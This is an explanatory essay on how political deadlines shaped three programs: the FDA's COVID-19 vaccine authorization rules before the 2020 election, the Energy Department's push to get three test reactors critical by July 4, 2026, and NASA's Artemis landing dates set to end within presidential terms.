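Stephen Hahn, the FDA commissioner, later told the Democratic-led House Select Subcommittee on the Coronavirus Crisis that Mark Meadows, the White House chief of staff, had privately pressed him to shorten the time before authorization. Hahn said Meadows had asked him to "try to shrink this as much as possible." Trump's interest in the election date is therefore well documented, but a president not facing an election would also have wanted a vaccine quickly.

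The White House had just pressed the FDA over another product, convalescent plasma, a treatment made from the blood of recovered patients. Trump reportedly wanted the FDA to authorize it by August 21, the Friday before the Republican convention. The head of the National Institutes of Health thought the evidence was too weak, and the FDA paused to gather more. It authorized plasma on August 23, the day before the convention opened. At a White House press conference, Hahn greatly overstated how many lives plasma would save, and apologized the next day. The FDA had been preparing to authorize plasma since July, so the convention may not have changed its decision. Still, the episode damaged the FDA's credibility shortly before it had to decide whether to authorize a vaccine for millions of healthy people.

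### The two-month rule

In a declared emergency, the FDA can authorize an unlicensed product if it may be effective and its likely benefits outweigh its risks. The FDA's *Emergency Use Authorization for Vaccines to Prevent COVID-19* (2020) set stricter expectations for vaccines. A vaccine had to be at least 50 percent effective in a placebo-controlled trial, with the lower end of the confidence interval above 30 percent. The FDA also generally wanted at least five severe COVID-19 cases in the placebo group, to check that the vaccine did not make the disease worse. And it asked that at least half of the volunteers be followed for at least two months after their last dose.

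Peter Marks, who ran the FDA's vaccine center, explained the choice two days after the guidance came out. According to *Marks sheds more light on COVID-19 vaccine EUA guidance* (Mezher, 2020), the problems that worried him, such as the nerve disorder Guillain-Barré syndrome, tend to appear within six weeks to two months of vaccination. In *Emergency Use Authorization of Covid Vaccines*, Krause and Gruber (2020), two of his senior vaccine reviewers, added that a vaccine's early protection might start to fade in the second month. They called two months the shortest period that could give some confidence that protection would last.

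The rule was a compromise. The FDA generally wants at least six months of safety follow-up before licensing a vaccine, and the World Health Organization had proposed three months of efficacy data for its emergency listing. A slightly shorter period would have been riskier but not absurd.

The FDA sent the draft guidance to the health department on September 21 and hoped to release it on September 23. That day, Meadows reportedly phoned Hahn and told him the White House would not approve it because it would delay a vaccine. That evening, Trump called the guidance "a political move" and said he might not approve it. Officials asked Hahn to consider changes. He refused, partly because the press would report any change and the public would trust the vaccine less.

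Hahn said that during the summer the FDA had settled on two months of follow-up, after reviewing past experience with side effects, and had told the companies informally as they designed their trials. If so, the rule predated the dispute over it. FDA officials knew by September that the rule would probably prevent a vaccine before the election, but this does not show that they chose it for that reason. The World Health Organization's longer follow-up period makes a political motive less likely.

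On October 6 the FDA published the standard another way, in an appendix to briefing papers for its outside vaccine advisers. The appendix summarized what the agency had told manufacturers, including the two-month median. Hahn had told the White House that the papers were coming but had not asked for approval. After the FDA posted them, Meadows called to say the guidance could go out, and the agency issued it within hours, as RAPS's *FDA issues COVID-19 vaccine EUA guidance after clash with White House* (2020) describes. Trump called the guidance "another political hit job."

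GBH's *FDA Releases Long-Awaited COVID-19 Vaccine Guidance* (2020) reports that two unnamed administration officials said the White House had only reviewed the guidance and not blocked it. That is hard to believe, because an FDA official referred to "the guidance we couldn't get out" in text messages the subcommittee obtained, and Hahn's account agrees with hers.

Publishing the standard on October 6 made it much harder to lower quietly, because everyone could then see whether a vaccine had met it. The standard was still not binding. The guidance states that it is only a recommendation, and the leaders of the health department, which includes the FDA, could reverse the agency's decisions.

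### Other barriers to an early authorization

On September 8, nine vaccine companies pledged to apply to the FDA only after a phase 3 trial showed that their vaccine was safe and effective. The pledge set no minimum follow-up time, so it did not rule out an application in October. But to get a vaccine before a trial had succeeded, the White House would have needed a company to break a public promise, as well as the FDA's agreement. The companies had a commercial reason to keep the promise, since people who distrusted the process might refuse the vaccine.

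In each trial, neither the volunteers nor the company's executives knew who had received the vaccine and who had received a placebo. An independent data monitoring committee could see the unblinded results, warn of safety problems, and tell the company whether the vaccine had passed a planned analysis. In October, Pfizer's chief executive did not know whether the vaccine worked, so he could not have told the president if asked.

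Companies also fixed in advance how many volunteers had to fall ill before the committee would look at the results. This kept them from checking repeatedly until chance gave a good result. Pfizer first chose 32 cases, and Drug Discovery and Development reported that the vaccine would pass if at least 26 were in the placebo group. With groups of equal size, 26 cases against 6 means an efficacy of about 77 percent (1 − 6/26). Some experts thought 32 cases were too few, and other companies planned to wait for more. After talks with the FDA, Pfizer raised the minimum to 62.

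The last barrier was a public meeting. The FDA said it would ask its advisory committee of outside experts to discuss each vaccine publicly before any authorization, and would post the briefing papers at least two business days before the committee met. An official who wanted to authorize a vaccine with a weak application would have had to do so after outsiders criticized it in public.

### The earliest date the rule allowed

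| Event | Date in 2020 | Days after the election |
|---|---|---|
| Pfizer announces its first efficacy result | November 9 | 6 |
| Pfizer applies for authorization | November 20 | 17 |
| FDA's advisory committee meets | December 10 | 37 |
| FDA authorizes the vaccine | December 11 | 38 |
| First Americans receive it outside trials | December 14 | 41 |

Pfizer announced that the vaccine it had developed with the German company BioNTech was more than 90 percent effective, based on 94 cases of COVID-19 among trial participants. With vaccine and placebo groups of equal size, at most eight of those 94 people could have received the vaccine.

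Pfizer still needed safety data. Its trial had begun in late July and gave volunteers two doses three weeks apart. To reach the two-month median follow-up by November 3, half of the volunteers would have needed their second dose by September 3 and their first by August 13, less than three weeks after the trial began. Pfizer had planned to enroll 30,000 people and later expanded the trial to about 44,000. TribLive reported that it did not reach 30,000 until the third week of September.

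Pfizer expected to reach the two-month median follow-up in the third week of November, so it could have applied no earlier than about November 16. The FDA took three weeks to review the actual application. At that pace, authorization could have come no earlier than about December 7, four days before it did. The choice of two months mattered, because a one-month median would probably have allowed an application by about election day if the efficacy result had been ready.

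### Did Pfizer hold back its result?

Pfizer slowed its own case count by storing nasal swabs from sick volunteers without testing them while it asked the FDA to drop the 32-case analysis. According to the Pulitzer Center, reaching 32 confirmed cases would have forced Pfizer to report a result from that analysis. The FDA agreed to the change on November 3, election day. The monitoring committee met on November 8, and Pfizer announced the result the next morning.

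Trump alleged that Pfizer and the FDA had deliberately waited. The Republican-led House Judiciary Committee (2025) took up a related claim from the drug company GSK. GSK said that Philip Dormitzer, who had moved there from Pfizer, told one of its lawyers in 2024 that three senior Pfizer researchers had deliberately slowed the testing until after the election. Dormitzer called the idea a "false conspiracy theory," according to Bloomberg Law's *Ex-Pfizer Doctor Tells Congress He Didn’t Delay Covid Shot Data* (2025).

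The pause is documented, but the evidence for a political motive is mainly GSK's account of a conversation that Dormitzer says the company misunderstood. Pfizer's researchers also didn't know whether the result would be good news for Trump. The pause did not delay the vaccine, because Pfizer had to wait for the safety data anyway, but it may have kept news that could have helped Trump from coming out before the election.

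The White House kept pressing the FDA after the election. On December 11, Trump told Hahn on Twitter to get the vaccines out, and Meadows reportedly demanded Hahn's resignation if the FDA did not act that day. Hahn had told Meadows the evening before that the agency had decided to go ahead, so the threat could not have saved much time.

### Lives lost and public trust

Critics argue that more people died during the worst months of the pandemic because Pfizer waited to apply for authorization. Pfizer applied 11 days after it had its efficacy result, mainly because it was waiting for safety data. About 5,000 American nursing home residents were dying of COVID-19 each week that winter. If every resident had received the vaccine 11 days sooner, and it was 90 percent effective against death, about 7,000 of them would have survived (11/7 × 5,000 × 0.9).

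That rough estimate is too high for nursing homes, since nobody could have vaccinated all the residents at once, but it leaves out everyone else. Supplies were also short. Pfizer expected to have at most 50 million doses worldwide by the end of the year, and half of those would have covered only about 12 million Americans, according to *Trump Baselessly Alleges COVID-19 Vaccine Announcement Was Delayed* (2020). It seems plausible that the delay led to several thousand deaths, and the number would be higher if Pfizer could also have had its efficacy result in October. Other factors besides the two-month rule also contributed to the delay. Britain authorized the same vaccine on December 2, nine days before the United States.

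The FDA's defenders reply that a vaccine can't save people who refuse it. Krause and Gruber warned that a shorter follow-up "could destroy the scientific credibility" of any authorization. In Pew Research Center surveys, the share of Americans who said they would probably or definitely get vaccinated fell from 72 percent in May 2020 to 51 percent in September. It rose to 60 percent in November, but the rule may not have caused the increase, because by then people had also heard that the vaccines worked very well.

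Even a small loss of public trust could have led to more deaths than an earlier authorization prevented. Gupta and colleagues estimated in Health Affairs in 2021 that vaccination had prevented about 140,000 American deaths by early May 2021. If an earlier authorization had saved 7,000 people but led 5 percent of those who would have been vaccinated to refuse, the two effects would have roughly canceled out. Nobody knows how many would have refused, but 5 percent seems plausible after the plasma episode.

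The extra follow-up could not catch every danger. GAO reported that severe allergic reactions appeared soon after the rollout, at about 11 per million doses of Pfizer's vaccine. Most occurred within 15 minutes of the injection, so a longer wait would not have helped. At that rate, researchers would have expected fewer than one case among the roughly 22,000 volunteers who received the vaccine.

### Russia's Sputnik V

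Russia registered its Sputnik V vaccine on August 11, 2020, after testing it on 76 volunteers and before starting a phase 3 trial. President Vladimir Putin announced the registration and said that one of his daughters had taken the vaccine. The name recalled the first satellite, and Russian officials presented the vaccine as a victory in a race. No public record shows that Putin set a date for the vaccine, so a political deadline is only a suspicion.

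Sputnik V probably worked well. Its developers reported in The Lancet in February 2021 that it was 91.6 percent effective in a trial with about 20,000 participants. Outside scientists found inconsistencies in the numbers and complained that they could not see the underlying data. But a large Hungarian study later estimated that the vaccine was about 86 percent effective against infection, similar to Pfizer's vaccine in the same population. Neither the World Health Organization nor the European Union's regulator approved Sputnik V.

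In a Levada Center poll in February 2021, 62 percent of Russians said they were unwilling to take Sputnik V. By the end of that October, only about a third of Russians had completed a vaccination course, compared with almost 60 percent of Americans, although Russia had offered free vaccines to adults for months. Sputnik V's early registration may have contributed to this reluctance, but many Russians already distrusted their government and its health system.

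Russia also gained little time by registering the vaccine so early. Moscow began its mass vaccination campaign on December 5, only nine days before the first Americans received Pfizer's vaccine outside a trial.

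## Three reactors by July 4, 2026

Aalo Atomics, a startup from Austin, Texas, began a nuclear chain reaction in Idaho at 12:20 a.m. on July 4, 2026, according to Nuclear News' *Aalo Atomics achieves criticality on July 4* (2026). Three other companies had started reactors in June. President Trump had asked for three reactors by the 250th anniversary of American independence, and four met the deadline. This is the strongest recent case of a government meeting a symbolic deadline, although three of the four reactors met it with tests that produced less heat than a human body.

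In Executive Order 14301, *Reforming Nuclear Reactor Testing at the Department of Energy* (2025), signed on May 23, 2025, Trump ordered the energy secretary to approve at least three reactors in a new pilot program, "with the goal of achieving criticality" in each by July 4, 2026. The order gives no technical reason for the 13-month deadline. For test reactors at the Energy Department's own facilities, another section allows two years from the filing of a substantially complete application.

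Kathryn Huff, who headed the department's nuclear office from 2022 to 2024, said that calling the timetable aggressive was "a pretty big understatement" (Brumfiel 2026, *The Trump administration has secretly rewritten nuclear safety rules*, NPR). She said research reactors usually take at least two years to build after construction begins.

### A chain reaction without much heat

A reactor is critical when each atom that splits releases enough neutrons to split, on average, one more. If this average is below 1, the chain reaction dies out, and if it is above 1, the reaction grows. At 1, it continues at a steady rate. The average doesn't depend on how many atoms are splitting, so the same reactor can be critical at 1 watt or at 30 million watts. World Nuclear News' *Valar Atomics achieves criticality in DOE Reactor Pilot Program* defines a zero-power test as one in which the reaction sustains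 itself without bringing the reactor to its full operating temperature or needing a fluid to carry the heat away.

Most of the figures below come from *Reactor Pilot Program Update*, a presentation by Theodore Garrish, the department's assistant secretary for nuclear energy.

| Company | Critical on | Heat in the test | Electricity planned from a power version | Time from final safety approval to criticality |
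|---|---|---|---|---|
| Antares | June 4 | Under 100 W | About 270 kW | 5 to 9 weeks |
| Valar | June 18 | Almost none, then 100 kW by July 2 | Up to 5 MW | 8 weeks |
| Deployable | June 30 | Under 1 W | 1 MW | 19 days |
| Aalo | July 4 | Under 10 W | 10 MW | 9 weeks |

Aalo's power reactor will have to produce 30 MW of heat to make its 10 MW of electricity. That is at least three million times as much heat as the July test produced.

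The difference matters for safety because splitting atoms leaves behind radioactive products that keep giving off heat after the chain reaction stops. In a reactor that has run for a long time, they produce about 6 percent of its full power just after shutdown, which is nearly 2 MW for a 30 MW reactor and less than 1 W for a 10 W reactor. If operators can't remove the heat from the larger reactor, its fuel may melt, as fuel did at Fukushima in 2011. A zero-power reactor can still injure the people beside it if the chain reaction suddenly surges. In Buenos Aires in 1983, such a surge killed an operator who was rearranging the fuel.

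Before the test, Aalo's president, Yasir Arafat, wrote in *Aalo's 2026 Plan* that such a reactor needs no elaborate cooling, has no realistic chance of overheating and poses essentially no risk beyond its site, so a company can build and license it very quickly (Arafat, 2026). He also planned engineering tests to measure how strongly each control rod slows the reaction and to check that the rods could shut the reactor down with margin to spare. Engineers have run tests like these since 1942, and the results make it safer to start a larger reactor later.

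Zero-power tests can't show whether the cooling works or how the fuel behaves when hot. Antares and Aalo ran their reactors without coolant. The Department of Energy (2026) announced that Antares's test "confirms that the reactor can operate safely," but a test without coolant at under 100 W falls far short of confirming that.

### How far the milestone fitted the date

Trump's order made criticality the official goal from the start, so nobody lowered it when time ran short. Under the order, the tests are meant to establish "fundamental technological viability," which a zero-power test partly does. It is reasonable to suspect that the order's drafters chose criticality because companies could reach it in 13 months, while a working power plant would have taken longer, but no public document confirms this.

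There is better evidence that one company, Aalo, cut the scope of its own project. In September 2025, Nuclear News' *Aalo breaks ground in Idaho* (2025) described Aalo-X as the company's first nuclear power plant and reported that it was on track to go on line by July 4, 2026. By February 2026, Arafat was planning a separate zero-power machine, the Critical Test Reactor, for that date. He expected Aalo-X to reach criticality in early 2027, although his post opened by promising Aalo-X by Independence Day. In July the Department of Energy (2026) announced the Critical Test Reactor's success but called the reactor Aalo-X.

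Deployable's test also differed from its product. It used a water-moderated variant of a reactor that the company plans to cool with helium.

Valar had a more ambitious target than the others. It aimed to produce power by July 4, according to POWER Magazine's *Valar Atomic's Ward 250 Becomes Second Reactor to Go Critical*, and had its cooling and controls in place when the reactor went critical. "Criticality proves the physics; power operations prove the engineering," the company said. NEI Magazine reported that on July 1 Valar used the reactor's electricity to run a desktop computer that briefly hosted a website. This was both a publicity stunt and a test. It required the reactor to make heat, remove it and turn some of it into electricity, which the other three had not tried.

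The department also interpreted the order generously. The third reactor it counted was Deployable's, and Deployable was not one of the ten companies in the Reactor Pilot Program. It had joined through the Nuclear Energy Launch Pad, a successor program that the department created in March 2026 to offer other developers the same kind of authorization. The department named Deployable as a participant on April 27 and declared the president's goal met on July 1.

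Nuclear News' *Deployable Energy achieves criticality at INL* (2026) concluded that the department had satisfied the spirit of the order but perhaps not yet its letter. Aalo largely settled that objection three days later by giving the pilot program a third reactor of its own. But the order had also called for a program "outside the National Laboratories," and only Valar's reactor, at a state-backed energy lab in Utah, was clearly outside one. The other three ran at Idaho National Laboratory, which probably made the tests safer because the laboratory has built and run dozens of reactors.

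### How the companies saved time

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), an independent agency with a public licensing process, normally regulates commercial reactors. The Energy Department has kept the power to regulate its own reactors, which used to be a handful of research and military reactors on government land. Trump's order extended that power to private test reactors that were under the department's control and did not sell electricity. It also told the department to use all its legal authority to eliminate or speed up environmental reviews. In June 2025, a department lawyer told the companies, "Our job is to make sure that the government is no longer a barrier."

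About 30 department experts and a dozen on loan from the NRC reviewed 11 designs, or fewer than four reviewers per design if they divided the work evenly. Michigan Public (2025) reported that the nuclear office also asked universities for volunteers to help speed up the safety reviews.

Before each reactor started, another group of department staff checked whether the company was ready to run it. They read the company's documents, interviewed its staff, watched demonstrations of its procedures and followed up on the faults they found. Seventeen of these reviewers came from the office that cleans up old nuclear sites, according to the Department of Energy's *EM Specialists Help DOE Achieve Criticality Milestones for Advanced Reactors* (2026). They worked outside the nuclear office that ran the program, but their recommendations went to officials in the same department, which had to meet the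 president's deadline.

The order also gave each approved applicant a team to help speed its application along. Some members were officials with the authority to approve or oppose that application, and all members reported directly to the energy secretary. Brumfiel pointed out that senior officials could use this arrangement to hurry the safety staff, but did not report that anyone had.

The companies raised their own money, so they did not have to wait for Congress to fund construction. They also relied a good deal on government facilities and transport. Antares and Deployable used existing buildings at the Idaho laboratory. Valar first tested a reactor core at a national criticality research center in November 2025, and in February the Air Force flew the parts of its main reactor to Utah. Aalo built its own facility, putting up the building in 36 days and the reactor hardware in 40, according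 to NEI Magazine.

The department also improved its odds by backing 11 designs when it needed only three to succeed. Suppose, for illustration, that each design had a 30 percent chance of being ready in time. The chance of at least three being ready would be 69 percent with 11 designs, but less than 3 percent (0.3³) with only three. The true advantage was smaller, because the projects shared reviewers and could all have been late for the same reason.

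This gave the program something close to schedule margin, because reviewers could hold back one reactor without making the president miss his goal. A subsidiary of the reactor company Oklo was also aiming for July 4 with its Groves reactor in Texas, but its review was still under way in May and it missed the date. The month's delay did not harm the program, and Patel (2026) reported on August 6, in *Oklo's Groves Becomes Fifth DOE Pilot Reactor to Reach Criticality*, that Groves had become the fifth reactor to reach criticality.

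By mid-June the department was less able to wait, with two reactors running and less than three weeks left to start a third. Deployable had received its preliminary safety approval on May 22 and its final one on June 11. Reviewers had much less to examine than they would for a power plant, because the reactor would produce less than 1 W and was in an existing nuclear building, so the fast approval doesn't show that they skipped anything.

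### The rewritten safety rules

In January 2026, Brumfiel reported that the department had rewritten more than a dozen of its safety and security orders and shared them with the companies but not the public. NPR calculated that the department had cut over 750 pages, about two-thirds of the total. The department could do this without public notice because the orders, unlike federal regulations, are internal directives.

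The department removed the principle that operators should keep radiation doses "as low as reasonably achievable," even when doses are already below the legal limit. It no longer required companies to assign an engineer to each critical safety system. It replaced a ban on most discharges of radioactive material into non-federal sewers with a recommendation that companies avoid them. The department also condensed seven security directives, totaling more than 500 pages, into one 23-page order that omitted the detailed requirements for emergency drills and the limits on guards' working hours.

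Edwin Lyman of the Union of Concerned Scientists, a group that has long criticized the nuclear industry's safety record, said officials were "taking a wrecking ball" to the system that had prevented another accident like Three Mile Island. Christopher Hanson, a former NRC chairman whom Trump had fired, objected mainly to the secrecy. He also doubted that the cuts would save much time, because detailed rules had told companies how to comply. Huff thought the radiation principle was worth reconsidering, because regulators had often applied it too strictly, but she wanted a public debate about the weaker environmental rules.

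The department had told NPR in December that it was "committed to the highest standards of safety" in nuclear research. About a month after the disclosure, it posted the new orders on a public website. It told NPR, which had requested the orders under the Freedom of Information Act, that it was doing so "to ensure broad public access," according to NPR's *Secretly rewritten nuclear safety rules are made public*.

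NPR reported that officials rewrote the rules to help meet Trump's deadline, which is probably right, but the deadline was not the only reason. The executive order separately required the department to revise its procedures within 90 days to speed up approvals, and Energy Secretary Chris Wright justified dropping the radiation principle partly by citing its cost to the industry. An administration that wanted cheaper nuclear power might have made many of the same changes without the deadline.

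Most of the safety deletions made little difference to a 10 W test, which needs little shielding and produces hardly any waste. They will matter more if the department authorizes power reactors under the same orders. The Union of Concerned Scientists, in *Breaking News Discovery of Rewritten Nuclear Safety, Security Directives*, warned that the changes might spread beyond the pilot program. The security cuts mattered immediately because a thief could steal fuel from a reactor of any power. Antares and Valar used uranium enriched to almost 20 percent, compared with less than 5 percent for Aalo and Deployable.

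### No reported accident

Neither the department's announcements of the four tests nor NEI Magazine's later account of Valar mentions an accident, injury or release of radioactive material. But announcements of a success are unlikely to report problems. The rewritten orders also reduce the records companies must keep and raise the worker radiation dose needed to trigger an official accident investigation, so a minor incident is now less likely to leave a public record.

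Four successful tests are even weaker evidence about rare accidents than the shuttle's 24 successful flights before Challenger. US regulators want severe core damage in a power reactor to happen less often than about once in 10,000 years of operation, and a few short tests can't measure a risk that small. The zero-power tests provide even less evidence about overheating, because their reactors didn't produce enough heat to overheat.

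### From test reactors to power plants

The administration celebrated the achievement on July 24. Investors rewarded it, and Valar had raised $1 billion by August. Kincer and Houghtalen (2026), who support the program and work for the clean-energy group ClearPath, called zero-power criticality a milestone "after the first leg of the race." They considered the data and experience more valuable than the reactors.

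Only Valar had reported generating electricity by late 2026. Its test reactor used a thermoelectric generator, which turns heat directly into current, but a commercial plant would need a turbine. To sell power, Valar would also need a license from the NRC. It had not publicly applied for one by August, and it was suing the agency over its authority to license some small reactors. NuScale, the only company with a fully licensed small modular reactor, took more than a decade to complete the licensing process, although Trump has ordered the NRC to aim for 18 months.

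In October, Valar's chief executive presented a plan for about 200 reactors to a hostile crowd in Price, Utah, and promised not to build them if the community didn't want them. The reactors' design still existed only on paper, according to *A $6B nuclear startup faces a hostile NIMBY crowd and a fight* (Wesoff, 2026).

Aalo's roadmap schedules the Aalo-X power plant for the first quarter of 2027, at least six months after the date the company announced when it broke ground. That is no later than Arafat's February estimate, so the plant's official schedule has not slipped again since July. Aalo and Crusoe, a company that builds computing centers for AI, also plan to power a data center in Idaho in 2027 (Patel (2026), in *Aalo, Crusoe Plan 2027 INL Demonstration Pairing Nuclear Power*).

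Antares expects to generate electricity from a new reactor in 2027 and to supply its first customers in 2028. Deployable had begun preliminary contacts with the NRC by July 2026. It plans to test its reactor at full power by July 4, 2027, and to have a version for ships by July 4, 2028.

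## Artemis and Moon landings timed to presidential terms

Kennedy's deadline for landing on the Moon fell after the last day he could have held office. Donald Trump's administrations have twice set a date for returning to the Moon, each time shortly before the end of a presidential term. The first was 2024, the last full year of the second term Trump was then seeking. The current one is the end of 2028, three weeks before his term ends on January 20, 2029.

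### How 2024 came and went

In March 2019, when NASA was aiming for a 2028 landing, Vice President Mike Pence announced that Americans would return to the Moon within five years. NASA soon named the program Artemis. Pence cited competition with China and Russia as his reason for hurrying. He did not present the date as the end of a Trump presidency, so the connection to the presidential term is inferred from the calendar. A reporter at a 2026 news conference, transcribed in Rev's *Artemis Update*, recalled Pence also saying that NASA would find new contractors if the current ones could not do the job.

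The 2024 deadline mainly sped up work on the lander. NASA had been developing a rocket, the Space Launch System, and a crew capsule, Orion, for years, but it had no lander to carry people from lunar orbit to the surface. NASA chose SpaceX to build one in April 2021, less than four years before the deadline. GAO reported the next month that NASA was developing the lander months faster than its other spacecraft, although a lander is more complex. In August 2021, NASA's inspector general found that the new spacesuits would not be ready until April 2025 at the earliest, which ruled out a 2024 landing even if the lander was ready on time.

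NASA dropped the 2024 target in November 2021, ten months after Trump left office. Its new administrator, Bill Nelson, blamed a lawsuit over the lander contract and too little money from Congress, and said the target had never been technically feasible. The landing then slipped to 2025, 2026 and mid-2027, according to IFLScience's *Artemis III has already been pushed back to late 2027*.

The 2024 date seems to have done little harm to safety, because nothing was ready to fly by then. It may even have kept a 2028 landing possible, because NASA might have ordered the lander later if it had stayed with its 2028 plan.

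### The return to 2028

Trump restored the 2028 goal in Executive Order 14369, which he signed on December 18, 2025. The order also calls for the first parts of a lunar outpost by 2030, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Executive Order ‘Ensuring American Space Superiority’ Targets Moon Return*. *Trump signs sweeping executive order aimed at 'ensuring American space superiority'* quotes a passage in which the order justifies American space policy by discovery, security and commerce. Jared Isaacman, who became NASA's administrator the day Trump signed the order, explicitly linked the landing to Trump's presidency in February 2026, when he told reporters that NASA had a path to landing astronauts "before the end of his term."

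The political meaning of the 2028 date is therefore much better documented than that of the 2024 date. But the 2028 date, like the Columbia managers' date for Node 2, began close to an ordinary estimate, since GAO had already warned that the landing would probably slip to that year. NASA could postpone the earlier Artemis dates without much embarrassment, but if this one slips by more than a few weeks, another president will be in office for the landing.

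### What has to work

SpaceX's lander is a version of Starship, its largest spacecraft, which uses most of its propellant to reach Earth orbit. SpaceX plans to put a fuel depot in orbit, fill it with a series of tanker flights, refuel the lander there and send it on to the Moon. The astronauts would follow in Orion and dock with the lander in lunar orbit. They would ride the lander down to the surface near the Moon's south pole, lift off in it, dock with Orion again and fly home.

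Nobody has transferred propellant this way before. Starship burns liquid methane and liquid oxygen, which are so cold that they slowly boil away in storage. Delays between tanker flights waste propellant, which can make more flights necessary. Charlie Precourt, a former astronaut on NASA's Aerospace Safety Advisory Panel, said in October 2026 that the panel had been told to expect 22 launches. Elon Musk, SpaceX's chief executive, replied that the number was wrong and that six to eight would be enough (Smith, 2026, *NASA Safety Panel Concerned About Artemis IV, Future Access to LEO*).

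The number of tanker flights greatly affects the schedule. At one launch a week, 22 flights would take about five months and eight would take two. If each flight had a 95 percent chance of success, a figure chosen only for illustration, the chance of every flight succeeding would be 32 percent for 22 flights (0.95^22) and 66 percent for eight. Tankers carry no crew, so losing one would probably hurt nobody, but SpaceX would have to investigate the failure and replace the fuel, leaving less time before the end of 2028.

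The safety panel, an outside group that advises NASA and Congress, had been asking since 2023 for a first landing that would attempt fewer new things at once. At that time, NASA planned to land on Artemis III, the program's third flight and only its second with a crew. The mission would have included the first crewed use of the lander, the first landing near the South Pole and the first use of new suits from Axiom Space. It would have depended on the first refueling of a lander in orbit. In its February 2026 annual report, the panel called this a "stacking of firsts" that "elevates mission risk and reduces margin," according to *NASA Safety Panel Warns of “High Risk” for Artemis III*.

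A rehearsal lets engineers find and repair faults before anyone's life depends on the parts involved. With so many firsts on one flight, the crew would discover many of the faults themselves, some on the Moon, days from Earth and with no other vehicle to lift them off the surface. The panel rated the mission high risk. SpaceQ's *NASA faces structural and budgetary challenges in low Earth orbit* quotes the panel's conclusion that NASA could not fly the mission as planned "with appropriate margins of safety."

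The panel also doubted that SpaceX would have the lander ready within the next few years. It was skeptical about landing a 52-meter vehicle, six times as tall as it is wide, on rough and dimly lit ground.

### The February 2026 redesign

On February 27, two days after the panel's report came out, Isaacman announced that Artemis III would not go to the Moon. Its crew would stay in Earth orbit in 2027 and practice docking with one or both of the landers NASA had ordered, SpaceX's Starship and Blue Origin's Blue Moon. NASASpaceflight (2026) described the new mission as explicitly modeled on Apollo 9, which tested the lunar module in Earth orbit. The landing moved to Artemis IV, and NASA hoped to fit two landing attempts into 2028.

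Isaacman said NASA had been working on the change in parallel with the panel, whose points he called "pretty obvious observations." The change also had a practical reason, since neither lander could have been ready to carry a crew to the surface in 2027 (*Accelerating Artemis*, The Space Review, 2026). Isaacman expected the original Artemis III to take about three more years, which would have put the landing in 2029, after Trump's term. The redesign made the program safer and, unusually, also gave NASA a chance of meeting the date.

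But it addresses only part of the panel's criticism. The table shows how much of the Artemis IV landing NASA or its contractors plan to rehearse.

| First-time operation | Planned rehearsal |
|---|---|
| Docking Orion with a lander | Artemis III crew, in Earth orbit |
| Using the lander's life support | Artemis III crew, in Earth orbit |
| Wearing the new suits in space | Artemis III if they are ready, otherwise possibly the space station |
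| Refueling in orbit | SpaceX's first propellant transfer test, early 2027 |
| Landing on the Moon | One landing without a crew, which SpaceX plans for late 2027 |
| Lifting off and returning to lunar orbit | None required beyond restarting an engine after the uncrewed landing |

Artemis III covers the operations that astronauts can practice near Earth. Isaacman said it probably would not need orbital refueling, which makes it easier to fly on time but leaves a critical step to other tests. The lack of an ascent test is the most worrying gap. Astronauts who can't dock with the lander can still go home in Orion, but they would be stranded if the lander couldn't take off from the Moon. The low test requirement may stem more from the terms or cost of the lander contracts than from the 2028 date, but that date leaves little time to add a test.

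The new plan also created problems. Isaacman wanted to keep the rocket nearly as it was and stop developing a more powerful upper stage. But the existing stage was out of production, and The Space Review estimated that NASA would have only about two years to adapt a substitute for a crewed flight in early 2028. NASA was now promising four missions through 2028 instead of one. Brian Babin, the Republican chairman of the House Science Committee, supported more frequent launches but asked how NASA would address the panel's recurring findings.

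### A successful flight and a shrinking margin

Artemis II launched on April 1, 2026, and took four astronauts around the Moon and back, farther from Earth than anyone had been before. NASA had hoped to launch in February, until hydrogen leaked during a fueling rehearsal. It then aimed for March 6, but helium stopped flowing properly in the upper stage, and managers rolled the rocket back to its assembly building. That they did this with the 2028 landing goal already in force is a good sign for NASA's launch decisions, although delaying Artemis II by a month did not force NASA to give up the landing date.

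NASA's estimate for Artemis III has moved back and forth since the redesign. Isaacman first aimed for mid-2027, then told a House committee in April that it would be late 2027, according to *Artemis 3 has been pushed to late 2027* (2026). In May NASA returned to its mid-2027 target. Blue Origin's New Glenn rocket then exploded, and Isaacman began looking for another way to launch the first of the company's landers, according to Spaceflight Now's *NASA head urges new launcher for Blue Origin’s moon landers* (2026).

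In a September email to employees, Isaacman said that Artemis III was about three months behind and that a summer 2027 launch was the "best-case scenario," according to Sauers (2026) in *Artemis III delays could threaten landing on the moon in 2028*. On October 23, officials said the mission was on track for mid-2027, the timing Isaacman had called the best case, with a fueling test around the end of 2026, Aerospace America reported in *NASA eyeing year-end tanking test and summer 2027 launch for Artemis III* (2026).

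NASA's margin before the end of Trump's term depends on how quickly it can launch again. The rocket's first two flights were more than three years apart. If Artemis III flies in July 2027, 15 months after Artemis II, another 15-month gap would put the Artemis IV landing in October 2028, about three months before the term ends. At Isaacman's goal of one launch every 10 months, Artemis IV would fly in May 2028, leaving eight months of margin, but a second landing would not come until March 2029. To fit both landings into 2028, NASA would have to launch about every eight and a half months.

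The lander, rather than the rocket, may delay the landing. IFLScience cited a Politico report on leaked SpaceX documents from November 2025, which indicated that Starship would not be ready to land astronauts before September 2028.

### The panel and NASA in October 2026

On October 22 the panel praised Isaacman's changes, including the new Artemis III, but said it would soon formally recommend that NASA re-examine Artemis IV's objectives, and potentially the design of the whole system, for "a more balanced approach to risk." It had asked for the same thing about Artemis III in February, in almost the same words. The redesign had removed some firsts from the landing, but the panel evidently thought too many remained.

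Precourt listed the timeline among the mission's challenges, along with the refueling flights and the limited landing test. Astronauts would also depend on supercold propellants on the lunar surface for the first time, in a place where they would have fewer ways to abort the mission than Apollo's crews had. The panel asked for a detailed plan of ground and flight tests for every objective. It did not ask NASA to abandon its 2028 target, but it would be hard to add a test flight and still meet that date.

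The panel was also concerned about NASA's ability to oversee the work. In its annual report, it had warned that experienced staff were leaving after budget cuts, and SpaceQ reported that NASA's workforce would fall to about 15,000 by the end of 2026, its smallest since 1960. Isaacman plans to rebuild expertise by turning some contractor jobs into government jobs.

The day after the panel's meeting, NASA said SpaceX and Blue Origin had streamlined their landers and changed how they would operate them. CBS News' *NASA says Artemis program adjustments improve shot at 2028 moon landing* (2026) reported that the agency would not choose between the landers until testing showed which was the obvious choice. Keeping both protects the 2028 landing date if one company fails, much as the Energy Department protected its July 4 goal by backing 11 reactor designs. But two landers offer much less protection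 than 11 reactors, and NASA staff have to prepare for both until the agency chooses.

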